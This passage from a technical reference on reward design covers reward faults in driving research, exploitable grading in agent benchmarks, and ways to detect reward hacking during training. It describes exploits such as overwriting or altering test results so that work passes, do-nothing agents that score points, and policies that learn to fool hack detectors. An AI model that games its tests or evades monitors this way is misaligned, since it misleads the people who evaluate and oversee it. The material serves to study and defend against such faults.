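The estimates depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but Knox and colleagues expect other reasonable assumptions to give the same rankings. For the crash in the crowd, the table lists −2,342 rather than the −515.71 they print, because the published reward gives −2,342 and their later calculations imply the same value.

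In the CARLA reward, each metre of progress adds 1 point, and a collision that wrecks the car deducts 0.00002 points, plus 2 for leaving the lane. A car that crashes after 500 metres therefore keeps nearly all of its 500 points. One of the nine rewards comes from a racing game, where a crash is less serious.

None of these rewards scores a crash above a safe arrival, so a car that could drive perfectly would gain nothing by crashing. The fault matters for a car that still drives badly, because it scores higher by driving than by staying parked. Staying parked is the worthless output here, and it scores too low, whereas in most of the earlier cases the worthless output scored too high.

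### How many crashes a reward tolerates

The two rewards that passed this check can still be too lenient. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated how often a car can crash before driving scores no better than staying parked. Write $G$ for the return of each drive and $p$ for the probability of arriving safely. The two choices score equally when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}, \qquad p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

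They call this $p$ the indifference point. It is the break-even probability with staying parked as the degenerate output.

In their worked example, a crash returns −10, staying parked −5 and arriving 10, so $p = 5/20 = 0.25$. At that point the car arrives once for every three crashes. On a 1 km route, it drives 1 km on the successful trip and half a kilometre on each of the three others. That makes 2.5 km for three collisions, or 0.83 km per collision. The general formula gives the same answer:

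$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{route length} = (0.33 + 0.5) \times 1\text{ km} = 0.83\text{ km}$$

For the crowd reward, $p$ is 0.962 on a 40-metre route, or one collision every 1.02 km. For the intersection reward, $p$ is 0.835 on a route of about 20 metres, or one collision every 0.11 km. Knox and colleagues estimate that a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would be acceptable even under the crowd reward, the strictest of the nine.

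A much larger collision penalty would stop the reward from tolerating frequent crashes, but it would probably bring back the opposite fault, a car that learns not to move. The comparison with the drunk teenager implies a standard of roughly 2,000 km per collision. To require that on a 20-metre route, the intersection reward would have to subtract about 180,000 points for a collision instead of the current 10. An untrained car that crashes on half its trips would then average about −90,000 by driving and −1 by staying put.

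Knox and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that the reward should describe the task and not depend on how well the current policy performs. A designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its full value during training.

### Hints in the reward, and tuning by trial and error

Thirteen of the 19 publications clearly used reward shaping, meaning they rewarded behaviour thought to help driving as well as the results of driving. Some penalised lane changes, for example, which also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues examined ten of the 19 closely, including eight of these thirteen. None of the eight separated its shaping rewards from the reward for the task itself or discussed a guarantee such as the one that potential-based shaping provides.

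Even a plausible measure of results can rank policies badly. Suppose a taxi earns reward for the share of the route it covers. A taxi that always stops halfway then scores the same as one that completes half its trips and declines the rest, although Knox and colleagues would prefer the second for their own commutes.

One suggested way to find loopholes is to take a drive with some undesirable behaviour, change it just enough to remove that behaviour, and compare the two returns. If the original scores higher, the reward probably encourages the fault. In one publication, racing cars failed to take the best line round the track partly because they were rewarded for staying in the middle. But the designer usually needs a trained policy to produce the drive, so this check can only partly be done before training.

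Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes, such as cars circling for points, in the driving research. They suspect that the researchers had already removed them by trial and error. All eight groups that described their methods had trained a policy, watched it drive and adjusted the reward until the driving was acceptable. This process easily catches a reward that produces a car that never moves, but it is less likely to catch one that penalizes crashes too lightly, because a car that crashes looks as if it hasn't finished learning.

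The publications alone rarely gave an outsider enough information to repeat the audit. Only one of the ten fully stated its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

### An agent that does nothing

Benchmarks for language-model agents are easier to audit, because a program can submit a trivial answer to every task and record the score. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) presented an audit checklist and applied it to ten widely used benchmarks. The checklist covers whether a task can be solved only with the intended skill and whether the grade matches what the agent achieved. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flawed tasks, and seven had flawed grading.

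On τ-bench, an agent plays a customer-service worker who can look up and change records in a database. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed under the airline's rules. A good agent looks up the booking, sees the rule and refuses. For these requests, the grader checks that the database is unchanged at the end, which is also true if the agent never did anything. An agent that returned nothing passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% of airline tasks passed by an agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model.

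If this grader supplied a training reward, the break-even probability on the airline tasks would be 0.38. Suppose a policy tries every task, solves 40% of the possible ones and correctly refuses 30% of the impossible ones. Its average score is $0.62 \times 0.4 + 0.38 \times 0.3 = 0.36$, slightly below the 0.38 it would get by doing nothing. On impossible tasks, even a policy well above the threshold would learn to stay silent as readily as to explain a refusal, because both earn the same point.

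Requiring a particular word or number in the reply doesn't necessarily stop trivial replies from passing. Some τ-bench tasks have this requirement, but the grader only checks whether the word or number appears somewhere in the reply. Zhu and colleagues wrote an agent that printed all the data it had, and it passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. A sounder check would require the agent to look up the booking and state the correct reason for refusing, without also listing other reasons.

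WebArena, which tests agents on websites, has the same fault on a smaller scale. When a question has no answer, a language model judges the reply and accepts an empty one. An agent that does nothing passes about 4.4% of the tasks.

SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests where the agent could overwrite them. An agent that replaced them with a test that always passes scored 100% without doing any of the jobs.

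Zhu and colleagues also measured how much KernelBench's limited test inputs inflate its results. They had a language model write extra tests, checked these by hand and ran them on Sakana AI's archive of kernels. The original grader had overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. On some tasks, the grader couldn't detect a wrong program with the original inputs. One such task makes $n$ numbers add up to 1 and then averages them, so the answer is always $1/n$.

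Graders can also fail good work. On OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs, 13 of the 46 browser tasks no longer worked because websites had changed, and a leading agent's measured success rate on that part was 28 points too low. In training, this error favours degenerate outputs too. If a grader passes the empty output on a share $q$ of tasks and wrongly fails a share $f$ of correct solutions, a genuine attempt earns more only when

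$$p > \frac{q}{1-f}$$

With $q = 0.10$ and $f = 0.28$, the threshold rises from 10% to about 14%. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes an audit for this error. Two language models review 150 failed runs on five benchmarks and attribute each failure to the agent, the grader or the task.

Nine of the ten benchmarks in Zhu and colleagues' audit were published without a score for any trivial agent, although scoring one is probably the easiest test on the checklist. The exception was GAIA, which included results for a plain search engine.

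The checklist's overall scores are less informative than testing a benchmark with an agent that does nothing. The project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives τ-bench 100 out of 100 for its tasks and 50 for its grading, but the paper presents the do-nothing agent's result as an example of flawed tasks. The fault could reasonably be assigned to either category, since the designers could change the tasks or the grader, but the score of 100 hides it, while the do-nothing agent reveals it immediately.

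### Programs that search for exploits

By 2026, researchers were using language models to look for such faults. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent reads the grader's code, lists possible flaws, writes an exploit, then tests and improves it. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

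BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. The nine included SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real software bugs. Its grader runs the tests in the same environment as the submitted code and accepts the results without verifying them, so a submission can alter them. A year earlier, Zhu and colleagues had given this benchmark the full score for its tasks and reported finding no vulnerabilities in its implementation. Their audit had concentrated on whether the tests were thorough enough, but thorough tests do not prevent a submission from altering the results.

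BenchJack can also repair graders by alternately attacking and patching them. On four benchmarks without fundamental design faults, this reduced the share of tasks it could exploit from nearly 100% to under 10%. On WebArena and OSWorld, it could exploit no tasks after at most three rounds. Another attacker might still succeed, since these results only cover exploits that BenchJack can find.

BenchJack reads the grader's code before writing its exploits, so they show what a grader allows but not whether a policy would find them in training. An agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench, which is probably a more serious warning for training than a perfect score that requires code a policy would seldom write by chance.

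AI companies use many of these benchmarks to compare finished models. A flaw in the grader then inflates a published score but doesn't affect what the model learns, unless developers also use the grader's scores as the training reward, as two groups did with KernelBench.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) distinguishes a misleading score from an agent that exploits a flaw. A grader may credit an empty file from an agent that gave up. The agent did nothing dishonest, so a search for cheating in its run would find nothing. If the score were used as a reward, training would still reinforce giving up.

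Checking the grader's code can also show how common a fault is. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) classifies nine graders without running any model. Only one, for the ComtradeBench benchmark, checked just the form of an answer or the agent's own report about it, so well-formatted invented data could score as high as correct data. In closer tests of three benchmarks, an empty submission scored 0.645 on one, so it would beat genuine attempts that averaged less than that. The other two passed the check.

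A grader can be coded correctly and still check the wrong evidence. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) points out that MedAgentBench, a medical benchmark, grades a change to a record by checking the request the agent sent and never reads the record afterwards. A designer who audits only the grader would therefore miss a fault in the software that carries out the request.

### How many flaws an audit misses

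An audit finds only the degenerate outputs that a person or program tries. Researchers can measure part of this limit by giving an automatic auditor a benchmark whose flaws people have already listed. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) does this with BIXBench. Given only the task definitions, five language models together exactly identified 83.3% of the known flaws. Adding summaries of what agents had done raised this to 87.5%, an increase of one flaw, which implies that the list had 24. Of the remaining three, the models partly matched two and missed one.

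A single model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, did much worse, identifying 45.8% of the flaws from the definitions and 66.7% with the summaries. It reported 114 findings in the first case and 105 in the second, several times the number of known flaws. Some of the extra findings may be real flaws that people had overlooked, but someone has to check them all. The measurement also doesn't cover flaws that neither people nor models have noticed.

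### Whether an audit would expose a flipped sign

Sign errors need their own test, because some of the checks above cannot detect them. Flipping the sign of the CARLA reward gives −501 for the crash, 0 for staying parked and −1,003 for a safe arrival.

| Test | CARLA reward | Same reward, sign flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Staying parked beats crashing | Fails | Passes |
| Arriving beats staying parked | Passes | Fails |
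| Arriving beats crashing | Passes | Fails |

For all seven rewards that failed the comparison between the crash and the parked car, a designer who checked only those two outcomes would prefer the reward with its sign flipped. A safe arrival has the highest return under all nine original rewards and the lowest after a flip, so an audit for sign errors should always include a successful outcome.

The indifference point doesn't reveal the error either. Negating all three returns changes the sign of both the numerator and the denominator, so $p$ stays the same. For the crowd reward, $p$ is 0.962 before and after the flip, but after the flip driving scores higher when the chance of arriving is below 0.962 instead of above it.

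The simplest way to check whether a pass-or-fail benchmark has its verdicts reversed is to submit a reference solution, which should pass every task but would fail them all under a reversal. Six of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined had an automatic reference solution. The do-nothing agent's score would also be a warning sign, since a reversal would raise it from 38% to 62% on τ-bench's airline tasks.

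With a longer list of outputs in an agreed order, a designer can reduce the comparison to one number. Count the pairs that the reward ranks correctly, subtract the pairs it reverses, and divide by the total:

$$A = \frac{N_{\text{correct}} - N_{\text{reversed}}}{N_{\text{pairs}}}$$

$A$ is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete reversal. The CARLA reward ranks two of the three pairs correctly, so $A$ is 0.33, and flipping the sign makes it −0.33. A clearly negative value on a list with both successes and failures strongly suggests that the sign is flipped. But $A$ ignores the size of the gaps between rewards, so the intersection reward scores 1 whether the collision penalty is 10 points or 180,000.

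If the designer has a trusted reward for comparison, the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of scores takes the gaps into account. It can be turned into a distance,

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

which is 0 when one reward is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and 1 when the sign is flipped. So this measure detects a complete flip easily, but it can miss other faults in this reference.

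One is a harmful constant added at every step. In the earlier example of the room with the stairwell, a robot that loses 1 point per step does best by falling, while one that loses half a point does best by crossing. The two rewards differ by half a point at every step, so their step-by-step correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. Comparing the returns of whole episodes would reveal the difference, because the episodes have different lengths.

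A step-by-step comparison may report a large distance between two equally good reward functions if they differ only by potential-based shaping, which changes the reward at each step without changing the best policy. Comparing returns over whole episodes avoids this, provided the episodes start in the same state and the final potential is zero, because shaping then shifts every return by the same amount.

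A grader's high correlation with the true verdicts can hide an error on a rare output. Suppose 500 of 1,000 sampled answers are right, 499 are wrong and one is blank, and the grader's only mistake is to mark the blank as right. The correlation is 0.998, yet a policy that always left a blank would earn full marks. The designer therefore has to score the blank separately.

All these tests also depend on checking the final reward value used in training. The reward model in OpenAI's 2019 run would have passed if audited separately, because the sign flip was in the code that used its scores.

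## Detecting the fault while training runs

During training, engineers have to catch any faults that an audit missed. The average reward curve is little help, because it plots the same reward that the policy is trained on. If that reward is wrong, the curve rises as the policy learns to exploit it. Jackson and colleagues write that a model that cheats in simulated training "simply posts a higher score".

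Suppose again that a solved task earns 5 points and each error loses 1, and that the policy solves one task in ten and makes two errors per program. If its programs average 40 lines, a log would record these values as empty files replace them:

| Empty files | Average reward | Success term | Error term | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 40 lines |
| 50% | −0.75 | 0.25 | −1 | 20 lines |
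| 95% | −0.075 | 0.025 | −0.1 | 2 lines |

The average reward climbs almost to zero, while the share of tasks solved falls from 10% to 0.5%.

### Curves that can reveal the fault

A separate curve for each reward term would expose this problem by showing the success term fall while the error term improves. Plotting these curves takes almost no extra compute, since the program has already calculated the terms. Engineers should log each term before the program scales it or changes its sign. In OpenAI's 2019 run, the reward model's raw score would have fallen as the flipped version rose. Separate curves don't help when the correctness term itself is wrong, because the judge that accepted "Thought process:" as an answer would have given those outputs high correctness scores.

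An increase or decrease in output length can be a sign of a fault. Responses shrank sharply in that run, and a bonus for each line of reasoning would make them grow. For a robot or a game player, the equivalent measure is the number of steps per episode. Length also changes for good reasons, such as when a policy learns to check its work, so a sudden change doesn't prove there is a fault, but it is a reason to read some outputs.

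Entropy measures how varied the policy's outputs are:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

A policy that always gives the same output has zero entropy, so a sharp fall in entropy can mean that training has settled on an empty answer. Successful training also lowers entropy, because the policy gives good answers more probability. A policy that writes random digits keeps a high entropy, about 2.3 nats per digit if all ten are equally likely, although its output is worthless.

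The share of empty, invalid or unfinished outputs is a more direct sign of the fault, but the program must count them before it discards any. Cursor originally dropped examples with broken tool calls, so a count taken from the remaining training data would have stayed at zero even as broken calls became more common. With GRPO, it also helps to plot the share of prompts whose outputs all get the same score, since identical scores stalled Mukherjee's run.

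An estimate of the KL divergence that stays below zero on average must be wrong, but a positive estimate doesn't show that the code is correct. If the code rewards drift by mistake, the estimate is positive and keeps growing. In OpenAI's run, the second flip had turned the KL term back into a penalty, so its curve probably looked normal.

The most informative curve tracks a score that the policy isn't trained on, such as accuracy on separate problems with a different grader. Computing this score takes extra time at every check, and it must not share the faulty code. If both scores pass through the same function that flips the sign, both will rise as the outputs get worse.

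Reading the outputs works even for faults nobody has anticipated. If a share $s$ of outputs is degenerate, a person who reads $n$ random ones sees at least one with probability

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

If 5% of outputs are degenerate, a person who reads 60 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They will recognise an empty answer immediately but may miss a program that only looks correct.

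The table below combines the theory and cases from earlier sections, and nobody has tested it as a diagnostic. Training reward rises in nearly every row, so the table omits it.

| Fault | What the other curves show | Separate score |
|---|---|---|
| Score has the wrong sign | Raw score falls; KL estimate looks normal and text stays fluent | Falls below the untrained model's |
| KL term has the wrong sign | KL estimate keeps growing; text often becomes incoherent | Usually falls |
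| Faulty KL estimate | Estimate stays below zero | Flat or falling |
| Avoidable penalty | Penalty shrinks, success term falls, outputs shorten | Falls |
| Bonus that a policy can farm | Bonus grows alone; outputs or episodes often lengthen | Flat or falling |
| Cost per step too high | Episodes end early | Falls |
| Software discards bad samples | Share of discarded samples grows | Falls |
| Grader accepts trivial submissions | Correctness term rises; outputs often become short and alike | Falls |
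| Input to one term is missing | That term stays exactly constant | The matching skill doesn't improve |

Ordinary training problems can cause some of the same patterns. For example, a learning rate that is too high can make text incoherent and increase the KL estimate. The curves therefore narrow the search, but an engineer still has to find the faulty line of code.

### Safeguards in a documented training run

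In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe an unusually thorough set of safeguards. They had taught a version of the language model Qwen3.6 to reason in Greek, but the model left out the requested answer line on 24% of questions and sometimes put the answer in its reasoning section. They used GRPO to correct both problems. The reward had up to five terms: for a correct answer, reasoning in the right language, including the answer line, finishing within the token limit, and obeying an explicit instruction about which language to reason in.

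Before training, they used the reward function to score 28 outputs designed to exploit it, including an answer with no reasoning, a string of numbers, and fluent Greek filler that calculated nothing. Building this suite exposed three exploits in the draft reward, which had given the filler full marks. They then made the reward terms for good behaviour depend on visible work, meaning an intermediate value that doesn't merely repeat the answer. This requirement is easy to meet, but a minimum length would have been worse because longer filler would satisfy it.

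The suite could not catch a term whose input never arrives. In a pilot run, the program called the reward without the field that held the language instruction. A line like this would have the same effect:

```
instruction = row.get("instruction")    # missing field: None
obeys = 1 if instruction and follows(output, instruction) else 0
```

If no instructions reach the reward function, the instruction term is zero for every output, and training proceeds without an error message as if the designer had never added the term. Kirouane and Petrocheilos changed their program so that it does not start a run that uses the instruction term if the training data contain no instructions. It also checks at the end that the instructions reached the reward function.

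A reward term can stop working for other reasons too. When the researchers limited responses to 1,024 tokens, about 90% hit the limit before finishing and got no credit for correctness. Training therefore improved only the format and how often responses finished. The researchers then raised the limit to 1,536 tokens.

During training, they stored every prompt, all eight responses to it and the score for each term, so that they could trace any suspicious number to the text behind it. With 2,000 prompts, this made 16,000 responses per run. Even if every response ran to full length, that would be about 25 million tokens, or very roughly 100 megabytes of text, which is easy to store but takes a person a long time to review.

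They also set conditions in advance for aborting a run:

- entropy collapses
- responses exceed twice their original length
- the reward rises together with the share of missing answer lines
- any reward term reaches its maximum early

The third condition is the most specific, because a model that is really improving should not omit more answer lines as its reward rises. The length condition detects only increases, so it would miss a collapse to two words, though the entropy condition would probably catch it. None of the conditions was met in the actual runs, so the results don't show how reliably they would stop a bad run.

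The last safeguard was a control run that gave every response a random reward. Shao and colleagues had found that some models improve even when trained on spurious rewards, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos decided beforehand to withdraw any claimed improvement that the control run matched. The table shows their results on separate questions.

| Training | Missing answer line | Answer in the reasoning section | Obeys an instruction to reason in English |
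|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 3.53% | 44.8% |
| Random reward | 22.1% | 3.61% | 44.1% |
| Correctness, format and finishing | 2.5% | 0.00% | 48.8% |
| With a language term | 5.6% | 0.04% | 45.9% |
| With an instruction term | 2.8% | 0.02% | 53.9% |

The control hardly changed, which is good evidence that the reward caused the improvements. But comparison with a control can't show that the reward is right, because a policy that learned to submit blanks would also differ from the control. Each run took about 78 GPU-hours, so the control added a third to the compute used by the other three.

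Accuracy rose from 73.7% to about 77%, but the researchers don't count this as a gain. In earlier fine-tuning, changing only the random seed had moved the score by 7.7 points. They estimate that reliably detecting a 6.3-point difference between two training methods would take about 11 runs of each. A separate accuracy score is therefore much more useful for detecting a collapse than a small decline.

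The separate score can be faulty too. At one point, a default setting switched off the model's reasoning during evaluation, and four GPUs ran for four hours without crashing but produced the wrong kind of output. The researchers noticed because they had rerun the original model the same day, and its rate of missing answer lines was 1.1% instead of the known 24%. Rerunning a model with known results takes one extra evaluation and catches this kind of mistake.

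### Stronger judges as a separate score

For open-ended questions, a designer can use stronger judges to check the grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, each with a rubric of weighted criteria such as mentioning a particular symptom. One language model checked the answers against these criteria during training. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any gap between the scores came from the graders.

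Every 25 training steps, the researchers found the criteria that the training grader had just begun to accept and calculated the exploitation rate, the weighted share of those criteria that all three panel members rejected. If the grader newly accepted 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejected 65, the rate would be 65%. A criterion is left out of the count if even one panel member accepts it, so the true error rate may be higher.

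| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | 39% at first, 65% at the end | 63% at first, 75% at the end |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

An ordinary test of the grader's accuracy understates the problem. GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted only about 10% of all criteria on the untrained model's medical answers. But training increases whatever earns credit, including the grader's mistakes, so these mistakes made up a much larger share of the credit gained during training.

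With the weaker grader, the training score kept rising until the end or just before it, even after the panel's score had levelled off or begun to fall. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, showed the same pattern, peaking at step 200 and losing a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, the HealthBench score was still improving at the last check.

The panel is expensive, because three leading models have to grade answers to 300 questions at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also propose a measure that needs no judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. They show the policy both the question $x$ and its rubric $C$, sample ten answers, and compare how probable each answer $o$ is with and without the rubric:

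$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\bigl[\log\pi(o\mid x) - \log\pi(o\mid x,C)\bigr]\;\text{per token}$$

If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is $\log(0.4/0.5) = -0.22$. As the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it, the probability without the rubric approaches the probability with it, and the gap approaches zero. Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak, so an engineer could have used the gap to decide when to stop training.

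However, this measure could miss a complete collapse. If the policy gives an empty answer with or without the rubric, both probabilities are 1 and the gap is zero, its best possible value. Mahmoud and colleagues checked that their policies' rubric-guided answers had not deteriorated, and anyone using the measure needs to do the same. Each check also takes 3,000 sampled answers, though they come from the policy itself and not from three larger models.

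Neither measure detects a bad rubric. Even after training with the stronger medical grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while the same judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. A useful check is therefore to ask some judges for an overall preference without giving them the rubric.

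These answers were worse than before but not empty, so the experiment tests a milder fault than most in this reference. It had one training run per setting, and the panel's members may miss the same faults as the grader. *MetaRubric* (2026) also evaluates with three stronger judges on separate questions, but it revises the rubric during training in response to the policy's errors.

### Penalising or removing detected hacks

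A program can also act on a warning automatically, by penalising suspicious outputs or removing them from training. Researchers have compared these responses by training Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on coding problems with a planted loophole that lets a submitted program replace the function that runs its tests. In an early comparison with three runs per setting, the model exploited the loophole in 79% of its answers after training without intervention. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a later paper on the same problem, adds a medical conversation task. Its best interventions performed about as well as training without a loophole and did not significantly increase hacking.

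Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran each setting ten times in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They count a run as hacked if exploits outnumber correct answers, or if the share of correct answers falls below half its original level. The second condition matters here because it catches a policy that avoids penalties by producing worthless outputs. The table combines the early comparison with theirs. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input.

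| Runs | Detector | Flagged outputs | Hacking | Coding performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Perfect | Penalised | About 0% of answers | Better than training without the loophole |
| 3 | Perfect | Removed | 0.9% of answers | Better than training without the loophole |
| 3 | Probe trained on similar loopholes | Penalised | 0% of answers | Better than with the judge |
| 3 | Judge | Removed | Two of the three runs | Much worse than with a perfect detector |
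| 10 | Probe trained on other data | Penalised | Most runs | Slightly below the untrained model |
| 10 | Judge | Penalised | Most runs | Slightly above the untrained model |

The perfect detector is only an experimental tool, since a designer who had one could simply repair the grader. The two probes' results may differ partly because of luck in three runs, but the probes also had different designs and training data. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on outputs from three earlier runs with the same loophole, it did suppress hacking, but this method requires someone to have found the loophole already.

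The break-even calculation also applies to an imperfect detector. In Wong and colleagues' reward, code that compiles earns 0.5 points and passing the tests earns 3 more. Suppose a flagged output loses 3 points and the detector is right with probability $\alpha$ on both hacks and genuine attempts. A hack then earns $3.5 - 3\alpha$ on average, and an attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ earns $0.5 + 3p - 3(1-\alpha)$. Trying scores higher when

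$$p > 2(1-\alpha)$$

With a detector that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 0.8 and an attempt with a 35% chance of success earns 1.25, which matches the figures Wong and colleagues give. The two earn the same when the chance of success, $p$, is 20%. With a detector that is right 70% of the time, this break-even point rises to 60%, so a hack earns more than an attempt with a 35% chance. Adding easier problems to the training set raises $p$, which may help explain why it reduced hacking.

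Wong and colleagues found that training against a detector can weaken it, so high accuracy before training does not guarantee good results. An engineer can keep one detector out of the reward and use it only for monitoring.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports better results for penalties in a different test environment. Penalties kept hacking below 20% while real performance continued to improve, and larger penalties worked better. Removing hacks from the fine-tuning examples used before reinforcement learning kept hacking near zero throughout. Telling the model to use the loophole during training, then dropping that instruction afterwards, suppressed hacking faster than penalties did, but real performance fell and only partly recovered. All these methods need some access to the true reward or to labels that identify hacks.

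### Canary problems

Including easily hackable problems in an evaluation set can reveal whether a policy has learned to look for exploits. EleutherAI calls these problems "canaries". The policy never trains on them, so exploiting them earns no reward. EleutherAI lists their effectiveness as an open question and has not reported a test.

Using more canaries makes detection more likely. If a policy exploits each one independently with probability $h$, at least one of $m$ canaries reveals it with probability $1-(1-h)^m$. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiments, $h$ was about 25% for GPT-OSS and under 5% for Qwen, so 20 canaries would expose GPT-OSS 99.7% of the time, but Qwen at most 64%.

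Canaries take few resources to run once someone has written them. But they only test for exploits that the designer knows about, and a policy may have learned a different one. If they leak into the training data, they also give the policy extra practice at hacking.

Very easy questions would give better early warning of policies that learn to give up. If a model gives a blank reply to a question that it nearly always answered correctly before training, caution is an unlikely explanation. Che and colleagues used a separate set of easy questions in this way, and it exposed the collapse within ten training steps.

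### Monitoring behaviour and stopping the run

Cursor noticed that its model was drifting towards asking clarifying questions by tracking how often it edited code. Measuring this rate on live traffic takes little compute and doesn't require judging whether an edit was good. But someone has to choose the right behaviour to watch, and the rate has no obviously correct value, because some requests are ambiguous. If the designer then rewards the model for keeping the rate steady, it may learn to make pointless edits.

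Cursor can release a new version every five hours, so small declines can add up quickly. If a pre-release test compares each version only with the previous one and misses declines of 0.5%, performance could fall by almost 10% over twenty releases without triggering an alarm. Comparing every version with a fixed older one would catch this.

User feedback is another check, and it now usually arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect this delay to grow as models work on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours or less often. A fault would then affect more work before anyone complained.

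A warning is useful only if someone can act on it. After the 2019 run with the flipped reward, OpenAI's researchers wanted labellers to be able to stop training, much as any Toyota worker can halt the production line by pulling the Andon cord. The labellers were well placed to notice the fault because their instructions told them how to treat explicit text.

An emergency stop cord works only if people see the current policy's outputs. In OpenAI's online set-up, labellers judged fresh outputs throughout training. But "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" reports that this set-up was hard to debug and recommends collecting labels in batches, then training the policy against a fixed reward model. Nobody would then be labelling outputs while the policy trained. A run graded by unit tests or another language model has no labellers at all, so an engineer would have to arrange for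 someone to read samples.

Automatic abort conditions can stop a faulty run when nobody is watching. A false alarm delays the run while someone inspects the outputs and resumes from a saved copy, but a missed fault can waste the rest of the run. In a 39-hour run like those of Kirouane and Petrocheilos, stopping after two hours would save about 74 of the 78 GPU-hours. For a model that learns from live users, as Cursor's does, the company can keep the previous version in service while someone investigates the new one.
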